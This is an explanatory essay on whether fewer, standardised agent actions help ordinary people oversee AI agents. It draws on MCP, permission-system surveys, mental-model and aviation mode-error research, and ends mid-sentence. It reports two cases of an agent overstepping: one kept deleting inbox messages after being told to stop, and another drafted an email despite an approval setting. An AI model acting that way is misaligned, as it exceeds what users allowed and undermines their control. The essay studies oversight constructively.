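# Does a smaller, standardised set of actions make AI agents easier for ordinary people to oversee?

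## What does it mean to give an agent a smaller or more standard set of actions?

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to carry out a task for a person by taking actions, such as sending a message, buying a ticket, editing a file or running a program. People without software training now give everyday errands to agents, and usually nobody else checks the result. One proposal for making agents easier for them to oversee is to give agents fewer actions and make those actions more uniform across products. This proposal contains at least four separate ideas, which have quite different effects.

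*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop in which the model plans a step, acts on its surroundings with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. "Harness" is the paper's term for the ordinary software around the model that turns its output into actions and feeds the outcomes back. A tool is a named operation, such as "send email", that a program offers for the agent to call. The agent's action space is the full set of actions it can take with its tools, including the values it can fill into each action. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example that ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if it has a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a way to run code with the right credentials.

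Suppose someone asks an assistant to plan four days in Lisbon for under €900. The assistant could have open access to the person's computer, where it can see the screen, move the mouse, type and run commands. This access lets it compare flights, write to a hotel and pay, but also empty a mail folder or change a bank password. Alternatively, the assistant could have only six fixed actions: search, read, draft, send, book and delete.

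The six-action version is smaller even though the version with a mouse, keyboard and command line has only three tools. Stein points out that a single mouse-click tool lets an agent perform a wide range of computer tasks, and general-purpose tools of this sort made up 14% of the public tools in his data but 45% of downloads. In a milder case, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, describes a database service with three tools, one of which runs any query that only reads data. The number of tools is therefore a poor measure of size. A better measure adds up the different inputs each tool accepts. If the first tool accepts v₁ inputs, the next v₂ and so on, the action space has v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ members. This is still rough, since "send" takes free text and has no practical limit on its inputs, but it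 helps show what the various proposals change.

### Four changes that look alike

Removing an action rules out any mistake the assistant could make with it. Without a "delete" tool, for example, the assistant can't misread an email and use that tool as a result. Narrowing an action keeps it available but leaves fewer ways for it to go wrong. The assistant might be allowed to book only refundable rooms costing up to €900, and to send messages only to the hotel and the traveller's partner. Claude Code, a coding agent, offers both options. According to Anthropic, which makes it, a rule that denies a tool by its bare name removes the tool from the model's view, while a rule with a pattern attached leaves the tool in place and blocks the calls that match.

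Both changes restrict the agent, but two tools may reach the same thing. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance that Claude Code's file tools and its command line can reach the same files, so a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Removing "delete" from a trip assistant therefore restricts it very little if it still has a command line.

Standardisation gives the same action the same name, effect and presentation across products, and by itself it takes nothing away from the agent. "Delete" might move a message to the bin in one mail service and erase it permanently in another, so a person who learned the word on the first service is badly prepared for the second. If both providers settle on the bin, people have one meaning to learn. A provider that also drops permanent erasure has removed an action, and any benefit might come from that instead. Agreement on such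 a vocabulary is some way off. NIST, the US standards institute, helped to gather about 140 experts to discuss how to classify agent tools, and the participants came up with several competing schemes, including sorting tools by what they do, what they can access and how much risk they carry.

Grouping an agent's tools changes what the user sees on the screen but not what the agent can do. For example, a settings page can place forty tools under four headings: "spend money", "send or publish information", "delete something" and "access private information". Yan (2026) gave these headings to people from outside the software industry in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. They are consequence categories, plain-language groups of actions with the same kind of effect. A heading restricts the agent only when the user attaches a rule to it ("never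 spend money") and software applies that rule to every tool underneath. The rule works as intended only if someone has sorted the tools correctly.

A company that replaces open computer access with six actions may well make all four changes at once. If its customers then oversee the assistant better, nobody can tell which change helped. To find out, an experimenter would have to change only the labels, or remove tools while keeping the labels the same.

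### A standard for calling tools

Agents already have one widely used standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but it standardises the form of an exchange rather than the set of actions. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, by its lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), puts downloads of the main developer kits at close to half a billion a month. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the exchange. An application requests a list of tools from a server, which is a program that offers them. The server returns each tool's name and the inputs it expects, normally with a description. The model picks a tool, the application sends a call with the values filled in, and the server returns the result. The server's developer decides what each name means. Names should be unique within a server but need not be unique beyond it, so "search"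 can search flights on one server and the user's mail on another. The protocol doesn't prescribe a particular user interface either, though it recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. Yan adds that no central authority verifies that names and descriptions fully describe what tools do, and Stein counted 177,436 public tools on 19,388 servers.

MCP does have a limited vocabulary for describing a tool's effects. Developers may attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. But many servers omit these hints, and no application displayed them in its approval prompts when the maintainers reviewed them on the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A developer can also mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The maintainers therefore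 do not treat the hints as binding, and they advise application developers to base safety guarantees on controls that do not depend on anyone's honesty.

### Enforced limits and instructions

A similar distinction applies to users' instructions. If the traveller types "do not spend more than €900", the model processes that instruction along with the rest of its input and will probably comply. If the booking tool rejects any payment above €900, such a payment fails even if the model ignores the instruction. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do, while the surrounding program determines what it is allowed to do. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

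Only an enforced limit restricts an agent, but the person using the agent may have trouble telling whether a limit is enforced. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems. Some rely only on the agent's best effort, some use a second AI model to judge each action, and some use fixed code with no AI in it. The paper also tests five commercial agents. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the system had tagged the request as needing no approval. A non-expert would reasonably have expected that setting to make the chatbot ask every time.

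### What "easier to oversee" means

Oversight covers at least three outcomes, and a change to the agent could improve one and leave the others alone.

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system can do, what it will do next and when it fails. Researchers can measure it by having people list what the assistant can do and checking their answers against its actual abilities. They can also describe a situation and ask what the assistant will do, or show a set of cases and ask which ones it will get wrong. The last task tests whether people know the error boundary, the line between the cases a system handles correctly and those it does not. Asking people how well they feel they understand the agent is easier but much less informative. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025) divides a mental model into how to use a tool, when to use it and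 what it can do. From a list of six actions, a user can learn what the trip assistant can do but almost nothing about when to use it.

Error detection means stopping or flagging bad actions, and no single percentage fully measures it. Suppose the trip assistant proposes 100 actions, 10 of them bad, and four people review them.

| Reviewer | Bad actions stopped | Good actions wrongly stopped | Difference between the two shares |
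|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everything | 10 of 10 (100%) | 90 of 90 (100%) | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 5 of 10 (50%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 0 points |
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0 of 90 (0%) | 0 points |
| Reads each request | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 70 points |

The person who denies everything stops every bad action but gets no trip. Only the careful reviewer can tell good actions from bad. Psychologists often measure this ability with d′, which is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of bad actions stopped, F is the share of good actions wrongly stopped, and z converts a share into units of the normal distribution. The careful reviewer scores about 2.1 and the coin-tosser scores zero. Even so, only 8 of the 17 actions the careful reviewer stopped were bad, because good actions are so much more common.

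Yan's experiment follows this logic. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. The task required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Yan reports the share of overreach blocked and the share of required actions completed separately. An agent can also make mistakes while staying within the request, such as booking the right hotel for the wrong week.

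Restricting an agent's actions makes it harder to measure how well people detect bad ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 8 of an agent's 10 bad actions. If software instead blocks 6 of the 10 before the reviewer sees them, and the reviewer catches 2 of the remaining 4, the reviewer's detection rate falls from 80% to 50%, even though two bad actions get through in both cases. To measure the reviewer's performance separately from the software's, an experimenter has to show the same bad actions to the reviewers of both versions of the agent, using only actions that both versions can take.

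Appropriate reliance means accepting an agent's work when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Detection concerns single actions, but here the person judges the finished itinerary or decides whether to hand over the errand at all. Measuring reliance again takes two numbers, because if seven of ten itineraries are sound, someone who accepts all ten without reading them makes the right decision 70% of the time. Researchers therefore report how often people accept sound work and how often they reject flawed work, neither of which a questionnaire about trust measures.

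### The hopeful argument

Practitioners already make a version of the case for restriction. Reid and colleagues write that limiting an agent's action space makes it more controllable and less able to cause harm, at the price of a less general agent. Willison finds MCP tools easier to audit and control than a command line with internet access. Reid and colleagues are addressing organisations, however, and Willison is a programmer. For a person planning a holiday the argument needs more steps:

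1. An agent with fewer actions leaves its user less to learn, so the user forms a simpler and more accurate mental model.
2. A user with a better mental model spots bad actions faster, without stopping more good ones.
3. A user who can spot errors learns when to accept the agent's work and when to reject it.

These claims all need testing. The claim that fewer actions give people a better mental model assumes that people learn from the list of actions. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of newcomers trying the commercial agents Operator and Manus, found that participants built their mental models from outcomes after the fact rather than from clear cues in the system. If that holds generally, a shorter list helps only to the extent that it changes what people see happen. A simple mental model can also be wrong, as when a traveller thinks that "book" only holds a room but it also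 charges the card.

The step from a better model to faster detection seems to me-too easily granted in most statements of the argument.

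## Do people predict a machine better when it can do less?

The argument for a smaller set of actions starts from the claim that people form a better mental model of an agent when it has fewer actions. No experiment seems to have varied the number of an agent's actions and measured how well non-experts predict it, so the evidence comes from related research, the oldest of which is about pocket calculators.

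### Calculators and control panels

In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the psychologist Norman distinguishes a user's mental model of a device from a conceptual model, the accurate and complete account that a designer or teacher draws up. Users form mental models by using the device, and these models can be technically wrong as long as they are good enough to get results. Norman found that people's models had many gaps, and that people forgot the details of devices they hadn't used for a while and confused similar devices.

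Norman watched experienced users think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems on three types of hand-held calculator. The basic four-function type needed two presses of its CLEAR button to wipe everything before a new problem. The more advanced types needed no clearing, but people cleared them anyway, often several times, and some admitted the extra presses were a superstition. Norman considers the habit sensible because one rule then works on every calculator, and users don't have to remember what each one needs.

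This supports standardising actions more than restricting them. People apply the rules they learned on one product to the next, whether or not those rules still hold, and they transfer more of what they know when the new product has the same look and layout. With CLEAR, this habit wastes a few keystrokes, but if "delete" works differently in two mail services, it could make people lose their messages.

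Norman's observations give less support to the idea that a device with fewer functions is easier to use. The four-function calculator was the hardest of the three types to use on his problems. Most such calculators could store only one number, so users had to plan where each partial answer would go, and they preferred to write some of them down. The most advanced type was difficult to learn, but expert users looked at a problem and immediately started keying in digits. An assistant that can draft messages but not send them may likewise leave its user with more to plan. Norman's observations were informal, though, and he did not set out to isolate the effect of the number of functions.

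In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) kept the controls the same and varied only what people knew about them. Their panel had a power switch, a three-way selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights, and the aim was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures for operating it, eight of which dealt with malfunctions. Half learned the steps by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and a story in which the panel fired the phasers on the Starship Enterprise. In the story, power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, and the selector determined which accumulator supplied the phasers. This group had to pass a quiz on the material before learning any procedures. In a second experiment, ten new participants had to work out the procedures themselves, some with the story and some without.

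| Measure | With the explanation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses across three later tests | 80% | 67% |
| Shortcuts used after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Actions tried per malfunction (second experiment, first two runs) | 8.8 | 16.9 |

Everyone had the same few controls, so the size of the panel can't explain these differences. Kieras and Bovair argue that knowing how a device works helps only when people can infer the right steps from it. The second experiment fits this well, since 89% of button presses by people who knew the story made sense given the positions of the switch and selector, compared with 50% by people who did not. Kieras later built a simulation, described in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, that predicts how long people pause before each action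 from how much inference the step requires. The timings from the experiment supported it.

However, people spent an average of 1,141 seconds learning the explanation and saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. In the second experiment, people without the explanation had caught up by their third run through the malfunctions. The explanation also encouraged people to give up on the device without pressing the firing button, a mistake that made up 28% of errors among those who knew the explanation and 5% among the rest. Nearly everyone mishandled one malfunction. The lights showed that the main accumulator was working, so the fault had to be in the phasers and trying the other accumulator was pointless. Most people tried it anyway, apparently because they had reduced several procedures to "if one fails, use the other".

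If this carries over to AI agents, a list of six actions, like the bare panel, explains little. The trip assistant's user would also need to know that "draft" leaves a message in a folder until "send" runs, and that "book" charges the saved card. The rote learners picked up most of what they needed by trial and error, but testing "book" that way would cost the user money.

A larger obstacle to the comparison is that users operated Kieras and Bovair's panel themselves, whereas an agent chooses its own actions. The panel's users had to know what each control did. Someone overseeing an agent also has to anticipate which action it will choose and whether the choice will be a good one.

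### Learning when an adviser is wrong

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn which cases a machine gets wrong. In their game, the player decides whether each object on an assembly line is defective. A simulated AI adviser called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents.

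With these payoffs, if p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting earns 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average. This is above zero only when p exceeds 0.8, so a player should accept only then. The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so players could not learn to spot defects themselves and could score highly only by learning Marvin's error boundary.

The researchers hired 25 workers per condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and varied three things:

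- **Parsimony** is how short a description of Marvin's errors can be. "He is wrong about red squares" is more parsimonious than "he is wrong about red squares and small circles".
- **Stochasticity** is how far the errors depart from any such description. In the clean version Marvin is wrong about every red square and right about everything else. In a noisier version he is wrong about only 85% or 70% of red squares.
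- **The number of features** is how many properties of each object the player can see, such as colour, shape and size.

Teams scored higher when one short description covered Marvin's errors than when it took two. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose, even though the extra features had nothing to do with the errors. But for a given number of features, scores rose when a longer description named more properties (for example, small red circles rather than small circles), because the errors became more specific. A narrower description also covers fewer objects.

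Players made the best choice least often when Marvin's behaviour was noisy both inside and outside the pattern that predicted its errors. When Marvin was sometimes right inside the pattern but never wrong outside it, the share of players making the best choice climbed towards 100% over the game. When it was wrong 85% of the time inside the pattern and 15% of the time outside it, that share stayed close to half. The payoffs may explain part of this. Outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's answer earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so even players who knew the pattern perfectly had little to gain from accepting.

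One player's record shows how slowly people can learn a machine's errors, even in an easy case. Objects had three visible features, and Marvin was wrong only about small circles. The player lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those. She then accepted Marvin's advice on small blue circles and lost again, several times. After she had learned about the blue ones, she made a mistake on a red one. She didn't realise that colour was irrelevant until around round 45. Bansal and colleagues describe her early model of Marvin's errors as over-fitted, meaning that it covered too few of them. Players could also over-generalise, for example by distrusting Marvin on everything small.

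These results probably overstate how well the average person would do. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying, but some of those workers may have tried and never found the pattern. Players also learned immediately whether each decision was right, whereas a traveller might discover only on arrival that a hotel was badly chosen.

Marvin had only two possible answers in every condition of the game, "defective" and "not defective". Even with so small a set of answers, players' choices ranged from nearly perfect to roughly chance, depending on the pattern of Marvin's errors and the features players had to keep track of.

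What people have learned about when an AI system fails can also go out of date. In a related experiment, Bansal and colleagues replaced an AI system with a more accurate one, and the human-AI team performed worse because the new system failed in cases where people had learned to trust the old one. Companies regularly update the models behind AI agents, so the trip assistant could keep the same six actions with the same names while its user's sense of when to check on it became steadily less reliable.

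*Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper from July 2026, notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors, even though it is important that people can spot errors and understand how a system behaves.

### Removing moves to reveal a goal

Researchers in automated planning have made a more direct case for removing actions. In goal recognition design, they change an agent's surroundings so that an observer can work out its goal sooner, and most of their methods do this only by removing actions. They measure success by worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), the largest number of steps an agent can take before its goal becomes clear.

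Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, give a formal definition. They assume that the agent always follows one of the cheapest plans for reaching its goal. For two possible goals, G₁ and G₂,

wcd(G₁, G₂) = the largest n for which some sequence of n steps begins a cheapest plan for G₁ and also begins a cheapest plan for G₂.

The wcd of the whole environment is the highest value for any pair of goals.

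In the paper's example, a robot starts in the middle of the bottom row of a five-by-five grid and has to reach either the top-left or the top-right corner. Each corner is six moves away, four up and two sideways. The robot can make all four upward moves before it turns, and until it turns an observer cannot tell which corner it is heading for. The worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), the largest number of moves the robot can make before its goal becomes clear, is therefore 4.

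Removing one move, the step up from the starting square, forces the robot to begin by going left or right. A robot that takes shortest routes goes left only if its goal is the left-hand corner, so its first move reveals its goal and the wcd falls to 0. It can still reach either corner in six moves, so the restriction doesn't lengthen its route.

This result gives the hopeful argument some mathematical support, but removing moves from the same grid can also hide the robot's goal. With every move available, the robot might go left at once and reveal its destination. Pozanco and colleagues find four moves whose removal forces it to take four steps before its goal becomes clear. The robot can then do less, but the observer also learns less from watching it, so the effect of removing actions depends on which ones are removed.

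A similar thing could happen with the trip assistant, because a short list of broad actions may be easy to memorise and still give users little idea of what an agent is doing. Suppose the assistant can only access the user's mail through an action called "find bookings". When she sees that action, she has a good idea of what the assistant is doing. If the designers replace several specific actions like this with one called "read", the list gets shorter, but she now sees the same action whether the assistant is starting a search for a hotel confirmation or for her bank details.

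People can know an agent's goal and still not know what it will do next. If every square on the grid is open, the robot has 15 shortest routes to each corner at the start. Removing the one upward move leaves five routes to each, so even if an observer knows the destination after one step, they still can't name the rest of the path. Pozanco and colleagues have to remove three moves before each corner has only one shortest route. In *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) call behaviour legible if it reveals the agent's goal, and predictable if an observer can anticipate the next steps.

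They illustrate legibility with an office robot that can move only down, left or right and never returns to a square. A manager watching it thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. Even with only three moves, the robot can follow a path that suits both errands, so she can't tell which one it is on. Its path is more legible if it takes a route early on that suits only the coffee delivery.

Their framework also suggests how removing options might make behaviour less surprising. An observer judges what an agent does against what else it could have done, so the same path looks stranger when she can think of many better ones. Removing the better paths should make it look more normal, but only if she knows they are gone. A user who still believes her assistant can telephone the hotel will be puzzled when it sends a third email. In the framework, the observer can also decide that none of her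 theories about the agent is right. The framework is a mathematical model of an observer, and the work involved no participants.

The wcd result depends on similar idealisations. The observer has to know all the possible goals and see every step. She also has to work out every optimal plan, which is hard for someone checking a phone. And the agent has to behave optimally. If a robot sometimes moved left for no reason, she could not reliably infer its goal from its first move.

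In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that agents behave optimally. They first had 200 Mechanical Turk workers move through grids of 36 squares towards assigned goals. A model that assumed shortest routes predicted 71% of the moves in a held-out sample, while a model trained on the workers' behaviour predicted 84%. The researchers then used the trained model to redesign 30 grids, making up to 20 changes to each, and had another 200 workers navigate either the original grids or one of three redesigned sets.

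Workers with different goals shared fewer moves on the grids that the researchers had optimised with the trained model, and an algorithm that saw only the first part of a worker's path guessed the goal more accurately. But the experiment tested how well a program could predict people, because Kasumba and colleagues wanted to help AI systems understand human collaborators. Whether a person could infer a machine's goal more easily on the redesigned grids remains untested. The redesign also made 20 changes to a grid of 36 squares, a bigger intervention than the single deleted move in the textbook example.

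### A small action set and a simple decision rule

Counting an agent's actions isn't enough to tell how predictable it is, because prediction depends on the rule by which it chooses among them. Anyone can predict a vending machine with forty buttons, because the button determines the snack, but nobody can predict a tossed coin, even though it has only two outcomes. Limiting an agent built on a language model to six actions doesn't make its rule any easier to put into words, because it still chooses each action based on everything in its input, including the user's request, the web pages it has read and the results of its earlier steps.

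If the assistant chooses among n actions based on k yes-or-no facts, such as whether the sender is known or whether the room is refundable, there are 2ᵏ possible situations. Describing its behaviour completely means listing one action for each situation, which takes up to 2ᵏ × log₂ n bits.

| Actions | Facts that affect the choice | Bits needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | about 5,450 |
| 6 | 10 | about 2,650 |
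| 40 | 7 | about 680 |

Cutting the list from 40 actions to 6 roughly halves the description, while keeping all 40 actions and removing three of the facts shrinks it by a factor of eight. These are upper limits, since real agents behave more regularly than an arbitrary table would. They also cover only one step, and longer tasks multiply the possibilities. But they are consistent with Bansal and colleagues' finding that extra features hurt players' scores. They also suggest that people might gain more from an agent that works in a narrow range of situations, such as messages from one hotel, than from one that uses a short list of actions everywhere.

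An experiment that shortens the list of actions would also have to correct for guessing. If an agent has two equally common actions, someone who knows nothing about it will guess its next one correctly half the time. With six such actions, the same person will be right about 17% of the time. Removing actions would therefore raise prediction scores even if nobody understood the agent any better.

Watching an agent for a long time may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an outside observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new setting from its behaviour in a familiar one. The paper makes the observer's task easier by assuming that the agent is competent and always picks what it expects to work best, and that the observer has complete data on what the agent did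 and what followed. It calls an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions in the new setting, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

One of their examples is a medical AI that has just two decisions available, treatment 0 and treatment 1. It has learned exactly how well each one works for ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The researchers construct two different models of the world that the AI might have learned. Both fit everything that the observer has seen, but they disagree about the new patients. Their equations give these chances of a good outcome:

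| Patients and the AI's model of the world | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% | Treatment 1 |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The AI is not even weakly predictable, although it has only two possible decisions. An observer who had watched it choose treatment 1 for years would expect it to keep doing so. She could be wrong, and she would not find out however much longer she watched it in the familiar setting.

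In other cases in the paper, the observer can use an agent's past behaviour to rule out some decisions, and this tends to be easier when the new condition was already common in the familiar setting. That gives users a reason to try an agent on varied errands before relying on it. If an enforced restriction leaves the trip assistant with no "delete" tool and no other way to delete anything, its user can rule out deletion in every setting, including ones that neither she nor the developers have thought of. In Bellot and colleagues' terms, she gets weak predictability without having to observe anything. She still doesn't know which of the remaining actions the assistant will choose.

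An experiment with non-experts suggests that people can sometimes manage an agent they understand rather poorly. In *Actionable AI*, Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) recruited 22 pairs of people, partly through flyers in cafes and supermarkets, to play a game with an AI-controlled cart. The cart moves left or right along a line to keep a pole balanced on top of it. One player could see the gates that the cart had to pass. The other could nudge the cart by moving and resizing two circles on the screen, but nobody explained what the circles did.

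After up to half an hour, 14 of the 22 pairs could steer the cart reasonably well, averaging more than one gate in a row. The best pair passed 92% of its gates and the worst 26%. Telling people beforehand that an AI system controlled the cart made no difference to their performance.

The circles attract the cart, but several players decided that they repelled it, like magnets. When the cart lurches towards a circle, the pole starts to tip the other way, and the AI then drives the cart back under the pole and away from the circle. The players' explanation is wrong, but it predicts what happens on the screen. It is the kind of functional model that Norman described, and it works as long as the AI keeps correcting the pole in the same way.

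One design lesson Boulard and colleagues draw from the game is to give users a "visible action space". Players could see the whole line on which the cart moved, including the edges of the screen where it would fail. The researchers believe that the single dimension also made the agent easier to understand. They did not test these ideas by hiding the edges or adding a dimension, so the lesson is only a suggestion. They also expect such a display to be much harder to design for medical diagnosis or large language models.

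The suggestion is still useful because it identifies something a list of tools lacks, a visible sign of where the agent is likely to go wrong. On the cart's screen, the agent went wrong at the limits of what it could do, and players saw that they had to be careful near the edges. A settings page that lists the trip assistant's six actions doesn't show the traveller that "book" is safe for hotels but unreliable for ferries.

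## Why do people lose track of machines that have only a few modes?

A short list of actions is easy to learn only if each action does the same thing every time. On many machines, the same command does different things depending on which mode the machine is in. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to turn on the DVD player, but turns off the television because the remote is in TV mode. Some people, including pilots, got so tired of this that they threw the remote away and went back to using a separate one for each device.

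A universal remote for a television, a DVD player and a radio has one power button, which controls a different device in each mode. Three separate remotes have a power button each. A person has three things to learn either way, but someone who picks up the DVD remote can see what it controls, while someone with the universal remote has to check or remember which mode it is in.

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in a textbook on human error, describes a mode error as a joint breakdown of person and machine. It requires both a user who loses track of the current mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. Designers can therefore prevent the error by giving each command a single meaning, without making users more attentive.

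### Trained pilots and a familiar autopilot

Most research on modes comes from aviation, where users are professionals with thousands of hours of practice. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how pilots of the Boeing 737-300 used its flight management system. Pilots can type a whole route into the system's computer or set single targets, such as a height or a heading, on a panel. They choose a mode, and the autopilot then flies the plane to the targets.

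The researchers first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies (15%). About two thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. These percentages may be too high, because pilots who had had trouble with the automation had more reason to reply, and they are less useful than the incidents the pilots described.

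Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. In the most common case, the pilot had set the autopilot to climb or descend at a certain rate, and this pushed the airspeed out of its target range. The system then switched modes to protect the airspeed, which could dramatically change the rate of climb or descent.

Another 54 reports concerned typing instructions into the computer. The airline ran three slightly different versions of the software, and the format for entering the same height restriction depended on the version. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the right format. This often happened when they were short of time, and in some cases it contributed to the aircraft straying from its assigned altitude. This is field evidence for standardisation, because the pilots struggled with a function they already knew.

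Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews train for the aircraft. The crews soon mastered the basic procedures, but even in the last sessions they had trouble with how the system's parts worked together. A pilot who could describe what the automatic throttle did in a normal take-off might be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

In the third study, 20 pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours' experience with this kind of cockpit, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse in unusual situations.

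Just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after a pilot has pulled them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left this step out. Of the four who included it, one believed it was standard procedure and didn't know what it was for. At 70 knots, the procedure most pilots described would have worked, because by then the throttle has switched to a mode that they can override. The aircraft's speed triggers this switch without any action by the pilot.

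Later the pilots had to say how they would cancel the automatic approach to the runway if air traffic control told them to turn away from other traffic. Seven knew no way to do it, and only three could name all three methods. Six wrongly thought they could cancel it by pressing the approach button a second time, which works with many other buttons.

The researchers also cut off the glideslope, a radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Two indications then disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, and the observer estimated that some pilots took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing something from a display may be a poor way to announce a problem.

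The study shows that experienced people can operate a machine well every day and still have a faulty mental model of it. One pilot told the researchers afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." But the results don't show how often pilots get into trouble on ordinary flights, because the researchers built the scenario around known weak spots and several of the tasks were questions about what a pilot would do. Everyone also flew with the same modes, so the experiment didn't test whether fewer modes would have helped. Nor was the system a small one, since it offered at least five ways to change altitude.

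### Where the surprises come from

Woods and Sarter summarised this work in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998). An "automation surprise", a term they had set out in a 1997 chapter with Charles Billings, occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected. They argue that the risk is greatest when a system acts without having just been given a command, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

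Early research on mode errors looked at machines such as word processors, which waited for the user. Someone who had lost track of the mode still had to press a key before anything went wrong. When a system can change its own mode and carry out a long sequence of steps, the user can also make a mistake by doing nothing. An incorrect setting may have no visible effect for a long time, which makes it harder to trace the eventual problem to its cause.

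Feedback was weak even though the information the pilots needed was usually somewhere in the cockpit, because they had to find it on several displays, combine it and work out what it implied. One complaint that Woods and Sarter collected was, "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." They report that crews generally discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. For example, a crew notices that the aircraft has flown through its target altitude, and by then they may have little time to respond.

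Automation helps mostly in the quiet parts of a flight, and it also tends to add work when the crew is already busy. When something unusual happens, the crew has to monitor and communicate more and decide faster, while also giving the automation new instructions.

The crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990 shows how one command with two meanings can combine with these problems. According to Sarter and Woods, the aircraft was in "open descent", a mode in which the engines go to idle and the automation ignores any altitude limits the pilots have programmed. One of the three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Further away, the same selection did not by itself change the mode. The pilot apparently selected a lower altitude without knowing how close the aircraft was to its target, so he had no reason to check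 for a mode change. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Displays can have the same fault as commands. In one aircraft, pilots used a single window to enter either a rate or an angle of descent. Although "two thousand five hundred feet" and "two point five degrees" are hard to confuse when spoken, they looked almost the same in the window, and the pilot had to check a separate mode label to know which one the autopilot would follow.

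A few of the pilots' mistakes seem to come from treating the system like a colleague. Five of the six trainees in the simulator and two of the 14 experienced pilots entered a new target at least once and then forgot to activate a mode that would pursue it. A human co-pilot who heard the new altitude would have understood that the captain wanted to go there. People who instruct an AI agent in ordinary language have even more reason to expect it to understand what they want, and it often will. That may make it harder for them to anticipate the cases where a setting silently overrides their request.

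Experienced pilots had learned to choose their level of automation. For a climb soon after take-off, 11 of the 14 used the panel. For an unplanned descent at 29,000 feet, where they had more time, 11 of the 14 reprogrammed the computer. Pilots may have preferred the panel when they were busy because its modes mostly respond only to direct commands, while the computer can start a series of actions by itself. However, the panel also needs fewer inputs and lets pilots keep their heads up, and the study can't separate these reasons.

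Most of these findings are about 30 years old, but the problem has outlasted the aircraft in which researchers first studied it. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) still describes automation surprises as a significant safety concern.

### Two diagrams that disagree

The cockpit studies involve dozens of modes and functions, so they don't show whether a very small system could cause the same trouble. Rushby (2002) answers this question in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, with an example small enough to check completely.

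Rushby describes both the machine and the user's mental model as state machines. A state machine is a diagram of the states that something can be in, with rules for how each event moves it from one state to another. Both diagrams receive the same events. If w is a sequence of events, M(w) is what the machine will do after it, and U(w) is what the user expects, then

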